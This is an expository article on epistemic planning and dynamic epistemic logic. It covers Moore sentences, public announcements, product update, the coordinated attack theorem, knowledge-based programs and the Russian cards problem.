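# Epistemic planning and protocol logics: how to bring about a chosen state of knowledge or belief

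## The problem: getting from one state of knowledge to another

Epistemic planning is the study of how to bring about a chosen state of knowledge or belief, such as one person learning a fact, another not learning it, or everyone in a group knowing it and knowing that the others know. Its formal language comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka founded in the 1960s, and from dynamic epistemic logic, which since the late 1980s has described how knowledge changes when people speak, look or keep things to themselves. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it without her finding out. Keeping her ignorant adds an epistemic goal to the classical artificial intelligence problem of getting the parcel home.

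*To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch 2020), a survey of the field, gives a smaller example. An examiner knows that a student has passed, the student does not know whether she passed, and the examiner wants her to know. He tells her, and then she knows. Saying something aloud is enough to make it known in this case, but it may not be in others.

Suppose the examiner instead says, "You passed, and you don't know it." This is true when he says it. But once she hears it, she knows that she passed, so the second half is false, which makes the whole sentence false. Philosophers call a sentence of the form "p is true and you do not know that p" a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p."

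The examiner cannot get the student to know the Moore sentence, however he words it. Write K_a for "agent a knows that", and suppose the student, a, knew the sentence, so that K_a(p ∧ ¬K_a p). She would then know both halves, giving K_a p and K_a ¬K_a p. Since whatever is known is true, the second implies ¬K_a p, which contradicts the first. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, showed that every statement a single agent cannot know has this form. Agent a can never know φ if and only if φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬K_a φ. A planner can therefore rule out some goals without examining any actions. The examiner's colleague, however, can know that the student passed and doesn't know it. To achieve that goal, the examiner has to tell the colleague and not the student, which a theory of public statements alone does not cover.

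### Worlds, knowledge and belief

An epistemic state consists of a set of possible worlds, the plain facts that hold in each, a relation for each agent that leads from a world to the worlds she cannot rule out there, and one or more worlds marked as actual. The exam example has two worlds: world 1, where the student has passed and p is true, and world 0, where she has failed and p is false. World 1 is the actual one. The student's relation leads from each world to both worlds, while the examiner's leads from each world only to itself.

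K_a φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world that a's relation leads to from there. So at world 1 the examiner e knows p, but the student a does not, because her relation also leads to world 0, where p is false. The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. In both worlds the examiner knows the result, so the student knows that he knows it: K_a(K_e p ∨ K_e ¬p). This makes it sensible for her to ask him. *Open Problems in Logical Dynamics* (van Benthem, 2005) uses the same pair of worlds to analyse an ordinary question and its answer.

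Which worlds are marked depends on who is planning. In Bolander's example, the birthday present may be at either of two post offices. An outside observer marks one world, but the father has to mark both, since his plan must work from either. If he plans to try the first office, the resulting model still has two marked worlds, one where he has the present and one where it is at the other office. His relation no longer connects them, because he will know which one he is in when he gets there, even though he can't tell now. The older kind of belief state in automated planning is only a set of possible situations, so it can't represent this difference between what he knows now and what he will know then.

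Knowledge and belief differ in the conditions placed on the relations. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, requires that every world lead to itself (what one knows is true), that whatever one reaches in two steps one also reaches in one (one knows what one knows), and that any two worlds reachable from the same world lead to each other (one knows what one does not know). In the two-world exam, the student's relation meets all three conditions. The standard logic of belief, KD45, keeps the last two but replaces the first with a weaker one, that every world lead to at least one world, so beliefs are consistent but may be false. If the student has failed but feels sure she passed, world 0 is now actual and her relation leads from both worlds to world 1 only. Then B_a p, where B_a means "agent a believes that", is true at world 0 although p is false there. S5 rules out this state because world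 0 does not lead to itself.

In KD45, an agent cannot believe a Moore sentence about herself. This depends on introspection, as a two-world example in Yamada's paper shows. In the example, p is true only at world 1, and the agent's relation leads from world 0 only to world 1 and from world 1 only to world 0. At world 0 she therefore considers only world 1 possible, where p is true and she does not believe it. So at world 0 she consistently but wrongly believes "p, and I do not believe p".

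A statement is common knowledge in a group when it holds at every world reachable by a chain of steps, each following some member's relation. In the exam example, these chains reach only worlds 1 and 0. In both worlds the examiner knows the result and the student doesn't, so it is common knowledge between them that he knows it and she doesn't. The result itself is not common knowledge, because one step along the student's relation leads from world 1 to world 0, where the result is different.

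Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled everything they know. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) defines it using the intersection of the members' relations, which keeps only the steps that all of them share. In the exam, no shared step leads from 1 to 0, so the examiner and student together have distributed knowledge that she passed. This is trivial, because the examiner already knows it. The notion is useful when no member knows the answer alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), one visitor knows that a friend is at home or at work, and the other knows that the friend is at work or at the cafe, so together they can conclude that the friend is at work.

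Two epistemic states can differ in structure and yet satisfy the same formulas about knowledge. They are bisimilar if their worlds can be paired, starting with the actual ones, so that paired worlds agree on the plain facts and every step an agent can take in either state has a matching step, to a paired world, in the other. In the exam example, attaching a mirror image of the state to world 1 gives the row of worlds 0, 1, 1′, 0′. The student confuses 0 with 1 and 1′ with 0′, and the examiner confuses 1 with 1′. The examiner is still certain of the facts and of the student's ignorance, because both are the same at 1 and 1′. The four-world state is bisimilar to the original two-world one. A planner can therefore replace any state with its smallest bisimilar version before planning, as long as the goal is stated in terms of individual and common knowledge.

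With distributed knowledge this shortcut can go wrong. In a state with just two worlds, 1 and 0, that neither a nor b can tell apart, the agents have no distributed knowledge of p at world 1. A bisimilar state has four worlds in a ring, 1, 0, 1′, 0′, where a confuses 1 with 0 and 1′ with 0′, while b confuses 0 with 1′ and 0′ with 1. No two different worlds in the ring are confused by both agents, so they do have distributed knowledge of p at world 1. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) raises the question of how talking could help the agents in one state and not in the other if each agent knows the same in both. Some researchers therefore evaluate distributed knowledge only in states without such duplicate worlds.

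### Public announcements

A public announcement is a true statement that all agents receive together. Jan Plaza gave the first logic of such statements in 1989. The announcement deletes every world where the statement is false and leaves everything else unchanged. When the examiner announces p, this removes world 0, and at the one remaining world the student knows p, the examiner knows that she knows, and p is common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch points out that the name is slightly misleading, because a public announcement doesn't need a speaker and can be a light that comes on in full view of everybody. If a particular agent, such as the examiner, makes the announcement, the others receive "the examiner knows that p" and not just p.

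The Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_a p is true at world 1 and false at world 0, so announcing it deletes world 0, just as announcing p would. K_a p is then true, which makes the Moore sentence false. Logicians call a statement successful if it is always true after being announced, and self-refuting if announcing it when it is true always makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a theorem that a successful statement becomes common knowledge once someone announces it, so a planner who wants people to know a true statement of this kind can simply announce it.

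It would be useful to recognise successful statements by their form. Plain facts are successful, and so is any statement built from facts and their negations with "and", "or" and "knows that", because these positive statements remain true when worlds are deleted. Some statements of ignorance, such as ¬K_a p, are also successful. Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard gave a full description of successful statements for a single agent in 2010, and *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) partly extended it to several agents. *True Lies* (2016) reported that researchers had long looked for a description of self-refuting statements about several agents without finding one.

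A planner who may repeat an announcement must also know when to stop, because a statement that is true when first announced can later become false. In the muddy children puzzle, several children have mud on their foreheads, each sees the others but not herself, and they hear that at least one is dirty. If two are dirty, "nobody knows whether she is dirty" is true in the first round but false by the second, because the dirty children have worked it out from the others' ignorance. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (Yamada 2026) studies statements that eventually become false when repeated, using a variant in which an announcement removes the agents' links to worlds where it is false but deletes no worlds. For each such statement, the same number of repetitions is enough from every starting state, and after that many the agents' beliefs are inconsistent. For the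 Moore sentence, the number is two. The first announcement leaves the student with only world 1. The sentence is then false everywhere, so the second announcement leaves her with no world she considers possible, which means she believes every statement.

### Event models and product update

Whispering, peeking and lying require a more detailed model, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes their central idea that people can be unsure about what is happening in the same way they are unsure about what is the case, so the same kind of structure can represent both. An event model lists the events that may be taking place and gives each agent a relation that links each event to those she cannot rule out while it happens. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for it to occur.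 It may also have a postcondition, which is a change in the plain facts, as when the father picks up the parcel and then has it.

Product update combines an epistemic state with an event model, and its rules are short:

- The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e whose precondition is true at w.
- From (w, e) an agent considers (v, f) possible exactly when she considered v possible from w and considers f possible from e.
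- The facts at (w, e) are those at w, with whatever changes the postcondition of e prescribes.
- The actual world is the old actual world paired with the event that actually occurs.

The following worked example of an update has the same structure as one that both van Benthem and van Ditmarsch use. Two people, a and b, are waiting for a's exam result, and neither can distinguish world 1, where a passed, from world 0, where a failed. World 1 is the actual world. The examiner telephones only candidates who have passed, and he may not have called them yet. He has just called a, but only a knows whether her telephone rang. The event model contains the event "call", with precondition p (a passed), and the event "no call", whose precondition is always true. Only a can tell the two events apart.

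Two worlds and two events make four pairs. At world 1 both preconditions hold, so (1, call) and (1, no call) remain. At world 0 p is false, so a call is impossible and only (0, no call) remains, which leaves three worlds in total. Agent a can distinguish (1, call) from the other two because she can tell a call from its absence. She still cannot distinguish (1, no call) from (0, no call), because she would have learned nothing if the telephone had stayed silent. Agent b cannot distinguish any of the three worlds, because he could not tell the original worlds apart or the events apart.

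At the actual world, (1, call), agent a considers only that world possible, so K_a p is true. Agent b does not know p, because he considers (0, no call) possible, and p is false there. He also does not know whether a knows p, because he considers both (1, call) and (1, no call) possible, and she knows p only in the first. Agent a knows that b is uncertain about both.

Other event models also let a learn p from the same starting state. What they do to b differs, and the choice between them is often the whole problem:

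| How a learns p | Events | Worlds afterwards | Where it leaves b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | 1 | 1 | Knows p, and knows that a knows it |
| b sees a open her result but cannot read it | 2 | 2 | Does not know p, but knows that a knows the result |
| b is unsure whether a had a call | 2 | 3 | Does not know whether a has learned anything |
| a gets a call that b does not suspect | 2 | 3 | Wrongly believes that a is still ignorant |

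If the goal is only that a knows the result and b does not, any row except the first works. If b must also believe that a is ignorant, only the last row works. The model in that row is no longer S5, because b no longer considers the actual world possible. If someone later announces publicly that a knows the result, this eliminates every world b considered possible, and b ends up believing everything. Preventing this requires models that rank worlds by plausibility.

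An announcement can only shrink a state, while product update can make it grow, as it just did. Sometimes the growth is only apparent: applying the telephone event model again turns the three worlds into five, but three of the five match (1, call) and the result is bisimilar to the three-world state. Van Benthem had conjectured that repeating an event model always produces only finitely many different states. Tomasz Sadzik refuted this in 2004 with a counterexample that needs only two agents who satisfy S5. A search for a plan can therefore keep reaching new epistemic states forever, even with a single event model.

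### Four tasks

With these definitions, we can ask how to get from a given state of knowledge to a desired one. This question covers several tasks, some harder than others.

Verification checks whether a protocol, a rule for which actions may or must happen in which situations, reaches the goal. For a given state and a fixed sequence of actions, one can compute the updates and check whether the goal holds in the resulting state. One can also calculate backwards, with laws such as this one for announcements: after φ is announced, agent a knows ψ if and only if, supposing φ is true now, she already knows that ψ would be true after the announcement. Applying such laws repeatedly turns a question about the future into one about the present state. For public announcements, verification takes time polynomial in the size of the state and the formula. For event models, the problem is complete for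 PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so the known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a finite list of available actions and a goal. The task is to find a sequence or branching tree of actions from the list that leads to the goal. If the list contains only the public announcement of p and the telephone call that b may suspect, and the goal is that a knows p and b does not, then the call is a plan and the announcement is not. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any plan exists. Candidates can be checked one by one, but there are infinitely many, so failing to find a plan among the short ones does not show that there is none.

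Synthesis starts without a list of candidates, so one must construct the action or protocol from the goal, and it may have to mention facts that the goal does not. In an example from van Ditmarsch, agent b knows p, agent a does not, and the goal is for a to know p without b knowing that she does. If the model has only two worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false, no public announcement achieves this. An announcement either deletes the world where p is false, in which case b sees that a knows p, or deletes nothing. But suppose there is a second fact q, absent from the goal, which is false, and a knows whether q is true but b does not. Announcing "p or q" then achieves the goal. Agent a knows that q is false and concludes that p is true, while b considers it possible that q is true and that a has therefore learned nothing about p.

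A protocol logic is a language for stating that a given protocol brings about a given goal, together with rules for proving such statements. Unlike verification, a proof covers every starting state that meets the stated conditions. The logic of public announcements is a simple protocol logic. It can be used to prove that whenever p is true, announcing p makes it common knowledge. Real protocols also have loops, such as "keep asking until somebody knows". Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss showed that adding sequence, choice and repetition to the logic of announcements makes it undecidable, which means that no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether it is valid.

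The literature often does not distinguish between these tasks. Van Ditmarsch equates finding out what to announce with "synthesizing" a plan. *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis* (2014) solves a planning problem in which the event model is given in advance. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) uses "synthesis" in another sense. Its input is a specification that already ties actions to what the agents know, and its method finds a concrete implementation through a series of verification problems. These usages are not wrong, but they make it easy to mistake a good result on one task for progress on another.

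The European Research Council funded a large project called Epistemic Protocol Synthesis, which ran in Nancy from 2013 to 2018. Its objective, according to the European Union's research database, CORDIS, was to move from computing the outcome of a known process (analysis) to finding a process that produces a desired outcome (synthesis). CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* called the results in pure synthesis "fairly modest" and reported far more results on planning in gossip protocols, where agents spread secrets by telephone, and on logics for reasoning about whether a suitable action exists.

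In 2005 van Benthem asked which states with the desired properties can be reached from a given epistemic state by a finite series of permitted statements. His example was a card puzzle. Two players hold three cards each and a third player holds one. The first two must tell each other their cards in the third player's hearing without revealing any of them to the third. Solutions existed for particular numbers of cards, but there was no general theory of how to hide information in public communication. The open problem is how to carry out all four tasks for a wide class of goals, starting states and agents. The class must include goals of ignorance as well as knowledge, starting states that the planner knows only in part, and agents who may be mistaken.

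## Before 2000: knowledge as a condition and a result of action

The planning programs of the 1970s could work out how to stack blocks or push boxes, but nearly all of them assumed complete knowledge of the situation. STRIPS, a well-known example from 1971, describes an action with three lists: what must hold beforehand, what may stop being true and what becomes true. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent who lacks some of the facts must also check whether she has the information her plan requires and, if she doesn't, work out how to get it.

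### Knowing which action to take

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, had already worked out the theory at length, with a safe as the main example. Anyone with normal abilities can make the movements that open the safe, but most people can't open it because they don't know which movements those are. In the STRIPS format, one would add "knows the combination" to the conditions for dialling, "knows the number" to those for telephoning, and so on for every action. Moore replaced these separate conditions with one principle: to reach a goal by an action, an agent must know which action it is. A stranger could act on the description "dial 11L-22R-33L" but not on "dial the combination of the safe".

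Someone who doesn't know the combination considers many worlds possible, at least one for each combination. In each world some sequence of turns opens the safe, but no single sequence opens it in all of them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who raised the problem in 1969, had suggested that an agent can open the safe if some action is feasible for her and would in fact open it. Moore objected that this condition is too weak, because if the combination is 11L-22R-33L, dialling it is feasible for everybody, and so on this account everybody can open the safe.

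Moore's definition of "A can achieve P by doing X" depends on what kind of plan X is:

- If X is a single action, A must know which action it is and know that doing it will make P true.
- If X is a sequence, A must know which action comes first, and know that after it she will be able to achieve P by doing the rest.
- If X is "if Q, do Y, otherwise do Z", A must know whether Q is true and be able to achieve P by the branch that applies.

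The rule for sequences lets an agent start on a plan before she knows all its steps. Suppose John is standing by the safe with a piece of paper, and he knows that the only thing on it is the combination. He can't open the safe just by dialling, because he doesn't yet know what to dial. But he can read the paper, and he knows that he will then know the combination. So he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling.

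This conclusion depends on a rule for how actions change knowledge. After an ordinary action, the worlds an agent considers possible are the results of that action in the worlds she considered possible before. A knowledge-producing action, such as looking or reading, also removes every world that is inconsistent with what she finds. When John reads 11L-22R-33L, he rules out the worlds where something else is on the paper. The paper carries the combination in every world he considers possible, so the combination is 11L-22R-33L in all the worlds that remain. For a single agent, product update gives the same result, with one event for each combination he might read.

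An agent often has to infer what she wants to know. A chemist who dips litmus paper into a solution wants to know whether the solution is acid, but what she sees is a colour. She learns whether it is acid only if she sees the colour, knows how it depends on the acidity, and knows that the test has just taken place. If she walks into a room and finds red litmus paper on the table, she learns nothing about the solution next to it. In STRIPS one has to stipulate that the test reveals the acidity, while in Moore's theory this follows from the general rules.

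Moore's 1977 axioms for knowledge, which course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003) reproduce, were an S5 logic. His 1980 version drops the principle that people know what they don't know. If John wrongly believes something, he doesn't know it, but he probably thinks he does.

The theory covers only the kind of ability that one person can explain to another. An expert on piano technique who has never practised can't play, and Moore treated skills like playing the piano as physical conditions rather than knowledge. His method verifies whether a given action or sequence of actions would work. He didn't try to generate plans, and he worked through the sample deductions by hand. *A First-Order Formalization Of Knowledge and Action For A Multiagent, Planning System*, an early response, mentions that Appelt had proposed a planner for Moore's theory.

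### The coordinated attack

Computer scientists also encountered the link between knowledge and action when they studied networks. A processor in a network can act only on the messages and events it has recorded, so a protocol must first get the right information to it. Jim Gray described an extreme case in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by sending messengers, who need an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured.

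Suppose every message gets through. General A sends B a proposal to attack at dawn. When it arrives, B knows of the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message never knows whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that the generals can never attack. They first showed that an attack requires common knowledge. Each general follows a fixed protocol, so his actions depend only on what he has seen. If A attacks, he also attacks in every other situation that looks the same to him, and if the protocol is correct, B attacks in those situations too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument B knows it. This holds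 whenever both attack, so it also holds in every situation that either general considers possible, which means each knows that both know. Repeating the step gives every further level, so the attack is common knowledge.

It remains to show that messages can't create this common knowledge. Call one complete possible history of the system a run. Take a run r in which some messages have arrived by time t, and a run r⁻ with the same start and the same clock readings in which none have. The theorem states that a fact is common knowledge at time t in r if and only if it is common knowledge at time t in r⁻. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived in r:

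- If no message has arrived, each general has seen exactly the same in both runs. When something is common knowledge, each general knows that it is, so two runs that look the same to either general have the same common knowledge.
- Suppose the claim holds for up to k messages, and that k + 1 have arrived in r, the last of them at B's camp. A can't tell whether that message arrived. There is therefore a run r′ that looks the same to A but in which it didn't, so at most k messages have arrived in r′. By assumption, r′ and r⁻ have the same common knowledge. So do r and r′, because A has seen the same in both. Hence r and r⁻ do too.

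Nobody attacks in a run without messages, so the attack isn't common knowledge there. By the theorem, it isn't common knowledge in any run, so the generals never attack under a correct protocol.

Halpern and Moses proved the same result for channels that deliver every message but with no limit on the delay. Even when the only uncertainty is whether a message arrives at once or after ε seconds, and the message carries no time stamp, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the sender and receiver never reach common knowledge. If the delay is always exactly ε, or if the message carries a time stamp from a shared clock, they reach it after ε seconds.

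A planner can achieve common knowledge in one step by making a public announcement, but can't achieve it in any number of steps with only unreliable messengers. One difficulty, also raised in *Common knowledge revisited*, is that the announcement seems to have to teach everyone infinitely many things at once. Halpern and Moses answered that the listeners enter a single state, in which each of them knows both the announced fact and that they are all in this state. However, they must all enter it at the same moment, and real listeners never take in a sentence at exactly the same moment. Strictly speaking, then, people can't gain common knowledge of anything new this way, and a public announcement is an idealisation, though often a safe one.

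Weaker goals can still be achieved. If the first k messages get through, they produce knowledge nested k deep, which is enough for some tasks. In the muddy children puzzle, k dirty children can work out that they are dirty once "at least one of us is dirty" is known k levels deep, but k − 1 levels are not enough. No finite depth is enough for the generals to attack. But if messengers get through often enough, there is a protocol under which, when one general attacks, the other very probably does too.

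A group with more reliable channels can approximate common knowledge. If a broadcast reaches all members within an interval of ε seconds, any member who receives it knows that within ε seconds everyone will have it and will know the same about the rest. Halpern and Moses called this ε-common knowledge, and it is enough for actions that must happen within ε seconds of each other. They also defined an eventual version, for actions that everyone must eventually take. The generals can't attain even that with their messengers, so no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

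### Programs that test what the agent knows

If actions depend on knowledge, one can write a protocol in terms of what each agent must know before acting. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) gave a full account of such protocols, called knowledge-based programs, in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. A program for agent i consists of clauses of the form "if t and k, do a", where t is an ordinary test of the agent's own state and k is a knowledge test, built from formulas K_i φ using "and", "or" and "not".

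In their main example, a sender S has to get one bit to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages. An ordinary program for S keeps sending the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The knowledge-based version is "if you don't know that R knows the bit, send it". R's program is "if you know the bit, but don't know that S knows that you do, send an acknowledgement". Over an unreliable line, these programs behave like the ordinary ones. But if every message arrives in the round it is sent, S sends the bit once and R sends nothing under the same programs.

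A computer can't run such a program directly, because the definition is circular. What S knows depends on which runs are possible, which depends on what the program makes S do, which depends on what S knows. Fagin and colleagues therefore checked candidate protocols. They collected all the runs of an ordinary protocol and evaluated the program's knowledge tests over them. If the program then prescribes exactly what the protocol does in those runs, the protocol implements the program. A program may have one implementation, several or none.

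A very small case shows all three outcomes. An agent has a bit that starts at 0. She can see only its current value, and in each round she either sets it to 1 or does nothing. As long as the bit is 0, every round looks the same to her, so a program that has her set it later would have had her set it in the first round. That leaves two candidates, setting the bit at once and never setting it. Fagin and colleagues used the programs in the last two rows of this table:

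| "Set the bit to 1 if you know that…" | Candidate: never set it | Candidate: set it at once | Implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is 0 now | Test true, so she should set it: fails | Test true: works | One |
| it will be 1 at some time | Test false: works | Test true: works | Two |
| it will never be 1 | Test true, so she should set it: fails | Test false, so she shouldn't set it: fails | None |

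The fault in the last row can also occur in a sensible program. Suppose every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. A sender who waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, and one who stops when she knows it has arrived sends it five times. Sending it once would be enough, so it is natural to write "stop when you know that R will eventually receive the bit". But if she is going to send it, she knows it will arrive, so she shouldn't send it. If she never sends it, it won't arrive, so she should. A draft of the 1995 book contained this program, and nobody noticed the problem for several months.

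Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, fixed this problem by having the sender stop when she believes that R would receive the bit even if she didn't send it now. Evaluating this condition also requires considering runs in which she departs from the protocol, which they ranked as less likely than the runs the protocol produces. With this change, she sends the bit once.

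Having several implementations can matter just as much. In another example from the 1995 book, a robot moves forward along a track from position 0, one step at a time and at unpredictable moments. It has to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor may be off by one, and it remembers only the current reading. The program is "if you know you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt". One implementation halts only at a reading of 3, which guarantees that the robot is at one of those positions. But the sensor may never show 3 as the robot passes through, in which case the robot never stops.

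Another implementation halts at readings of 3, 4 or 5. By itself, a reading of 5 could mean position 6. But a robot that follows this rule never gets past position 4, because the sensor there can show only 3, 4 or 5, and the robot halts at any of these. A reading of 5 therefore means position 4, so it is safe to halt. Both protocols implement the same program, but only this one always reaches the goal.

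Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, gave a condition under which a program has exactly one implementation. They also determined how hard it is to decide, in a finite setting, whether a program has exactly one implementation, or any at all. The implementation is unique, for example, when all agents can see a common clock and the tests are only about the present. The starting states then determine the results of the first round's tests, which determine the actions and therefore the states after that round, and each later round follows in the same way. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) automates this construction for programs without loops. If loops are allowed, agents who remember everything may need unlimited memory.

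For a single agent with perfect memory, *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) shows how to construct an implementation whenever one exists. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) describes a partly automatic method. The user guesses an ordinary condition for each knowledge test, a program checks whether the two always agree, and the user revises the guess until they do. In all of these methods, someone has already decided which knowledge should lead to which action.

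### Planning with sensing

A planner has to find the program as well. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, defined this task for a robot that can gather information as it acts. He used a version of McCarthy's situation calculus, a logical language in which each action leads from one situation to the next. This version includes sensing actions, which change what the robot knows. A plan is a program in a simple robot language, and the robot must know from the outset that running it will achieve the goal.

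Suppose a robot wants to open a door and doesn't know whether it is locked. Pushing opens an unlocked door but jams a locked one, and flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked. The sequence "push" works if the door is unlocked, and "flip, then push" works if it is locked, but neither sequence works in both cases.

The program "if the door is unlocked, push, otherwise flip and push" has the right action for each case, but the robot can't carry it out without first checking the lock, because it doesn't know which branch to take. When planning, it doesn't know what it will find, but it knows that after checking it will know whether the door is locked, which is what Moore's rule for conditional plans requires. Levesque used his definition to test a small plan of this kind and versions of it with missing or redundant sensing. He also examined whether the robot language can express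 a plan for every goal that seems intuitively achievable.

Herzig, Lang and Marquis, in *Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic*, later moved this kind of planning into S5. They described the robot's knowledge with epistemic formulas and showed how to compute the effects of physical and sensing actions, either forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. For a single S5 agent, an epistemic state is a set of possible situations with one marked as actual. With n plain facts there are at most 2ⁿ situations, so the planner has only finitely many epistemic states to search. With two agents there are infinitely many, because each may be uncertain about what the other knows, at any depth.

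## 2003 to 2010: checking a protocol whose purpose is known to everyone

When a goal includes keeping someone ignorant, that person may know what the others are trying to do and draw conclusions from it. Logicians studied this difficulty mainly through the card puzzle from section 1, known as the Russian cards problem, which comes from the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad of 2000. Van Ditmarsch brought the puzzle into dynamic epistemic logic in *The Russian cards problem* (2003).

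The seven cards are numbered 0 to 6. Anne and Bill are dealt three each, and Cath gets the last one. Each player sees only their own cards. Anne and Bill must tell each other their hands through true public statements, without Cath learning who holds any of the other cards. All of this is common knowledge. Cath has unlimited computing power, so a code that is only slow to break would not keep the hands secret from her. There are 140 possible deals, and the examples below use the one where Anne has 0, 1 and 2 (012 for short), Bill has 345 and Cath has 6.

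### A solution with five hands

*The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004) gives this solution. Anne says, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246." Bill replies, "Cath has card 6."

Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, so he can rule out 034, 056, 135 and 246, which leaves 012. He would have learned Anne's hand whatever cards he held. Any two hands on the list share at most one card, so together they contain at least five of the seven cards. That leaves at most two cards outside both hands, and Bill holds three, so he can always rule out at least one of the two hands.

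Cath can strike out only the hands that contain 6. That leaves 012, 034 and 135. Each of the cards 0 to 5 is in at least one of these hands and missing from at least one, so she can't tell who holds any of them. She would have been just as ignorant with any other card:

| Cath's card | Hands Anne may have, as far as Cath knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
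| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

Everybody can work out this table, so after Anne's announcement it is common knowledge that Cath is ignorant. Anne then learns Bill's hand from his reply, because he must hold the three cards that neither she nor Cath has. Cath learns nothing from the reply, because she knows her own card and already knew that Bill could work it out.

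Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues (2005) confirmed this solution in *Model Checking Russian Cards* with three model checkers, programs that compute whether a formula is true in a given model. No check took more than a few minutes. However, they tested one list for one deal, not a rule that tells Anne what to announce with any hand.

### When Cath knows what Anne is trying to do

Suppose Anne says instead, "I have 012, or I have none of those three cards." Van Ditmarsch (2002) used this example in *Keeping secrets with public communication* to show how a careful announcement can fail. Bill has 345, so if Anne had none of 0, 1 and 2, only card 6 would be left for her, and he concludes that she has 012. Cath has 6 and considers both 012 and 345 possible for Anne, so she doesn't know who holds any of the other cards. Anne can foresee this, because she knows from her own hand that Cath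 has 3, 4, 5 or 6, and in each case Cath would consider 012 and one other hand possible.

But Cath can work out that Anne doesn't have 345. If Anne had 345, she would have had to allow for Cath holding 0. Cath would then have known that Anne didn't have 012, so Anne had none of 0, 1 and 2, and Bill had 1 and 2. Anne would not have taken that risk, so she must have 012, and Cath now knows the whole deal.

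After Anne's announcement, the statement "Cath doesn't know any of the others' cards" is true, but like the Moore sentence, it becomes false if somebody announces it. Van Ditmarsch therefore called an announcement safe only if it makes Cath's ignorance common knowledge. Cath then gains nothing by assuming that Anne meant to keep her ignorant, because announcing what is already common knowledge eliminates no world that matters to any of the players. The five-hand list passes this test, and "012 or none of those" fails it.

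Van Ditmarsch also showed that anything a player can say in this game amounts to a list of possible hands. A program can therefore find every solution for a given deal by trying all the lists. Later work on group announcements made it possible to express the existence of a solution as a formula.

Adding a hand to the list makes Anne's statement weaker, but it can still help Cath. Van Ditmarsch added 245 to the five hands above. Bill, with 345, still learns that Anne has 012, but with 013 he couldn't tell 245 from 246. If everyone knows that the exchange will end with Bill's reply, Cath can infer that Anne wouldn't have used this list with 245 or 246, because Bill might have had 013. That leaves 012, 034, 056 and 135. Anne wouldn't have used the list with 135 either, because Cath might have held 0 and would then have learned Anne's entire hand. The other three hands all contain 0, so Cath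 learns that Anne has card 0.

This argument fails if the exchange may go on for longer, and the six-hand list then looks like a new solution. Van Ditmarsch checked whether Anne and Bill could finish the exchange if she had 245 and he had 013. Bill has 2²² possible replies, about four million, but van Ditmarsch grouped them and showed that none leads to a solution. Players who know this can rule out 245 after all, which leaves the five-hand list.

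Cath may also know the rule by which Anne chooses her words. *Verifying Epistemic Protocols under Common Knowledge* (Wang, Kuppusamy and van Eijck, 2009) gives an example with five cards, where Anne has 01, Bill has 24 and Cath has 3. Anne says, "I have 01, 23, 24 or 34", which is her own hand plus every pair from the other three cards. From their own cards, Bill can rule out every pair but 01, and Cath every pair but 01 and 24. If Cath knows the goal is for Bill to learn Anne's hand, she can also rule out 24, because Bill would then have 01 and couldn't have learned Anne's hand. If she knows the rule, she can find Anne's hand without looking at her own card, because it is the only pair in the announcement that shares no card with the others.

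People who use a protocol repeatedly can't expect to keep it secret, so it must still work when its rules and its goal are common knowledge. Cryptographers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. It also applies to the five-hand solution, where card 0 is in three of the hands. If Anne's rule always put her actual hand among three that share a card, anyone who knew the rule would learn that she holds that card.

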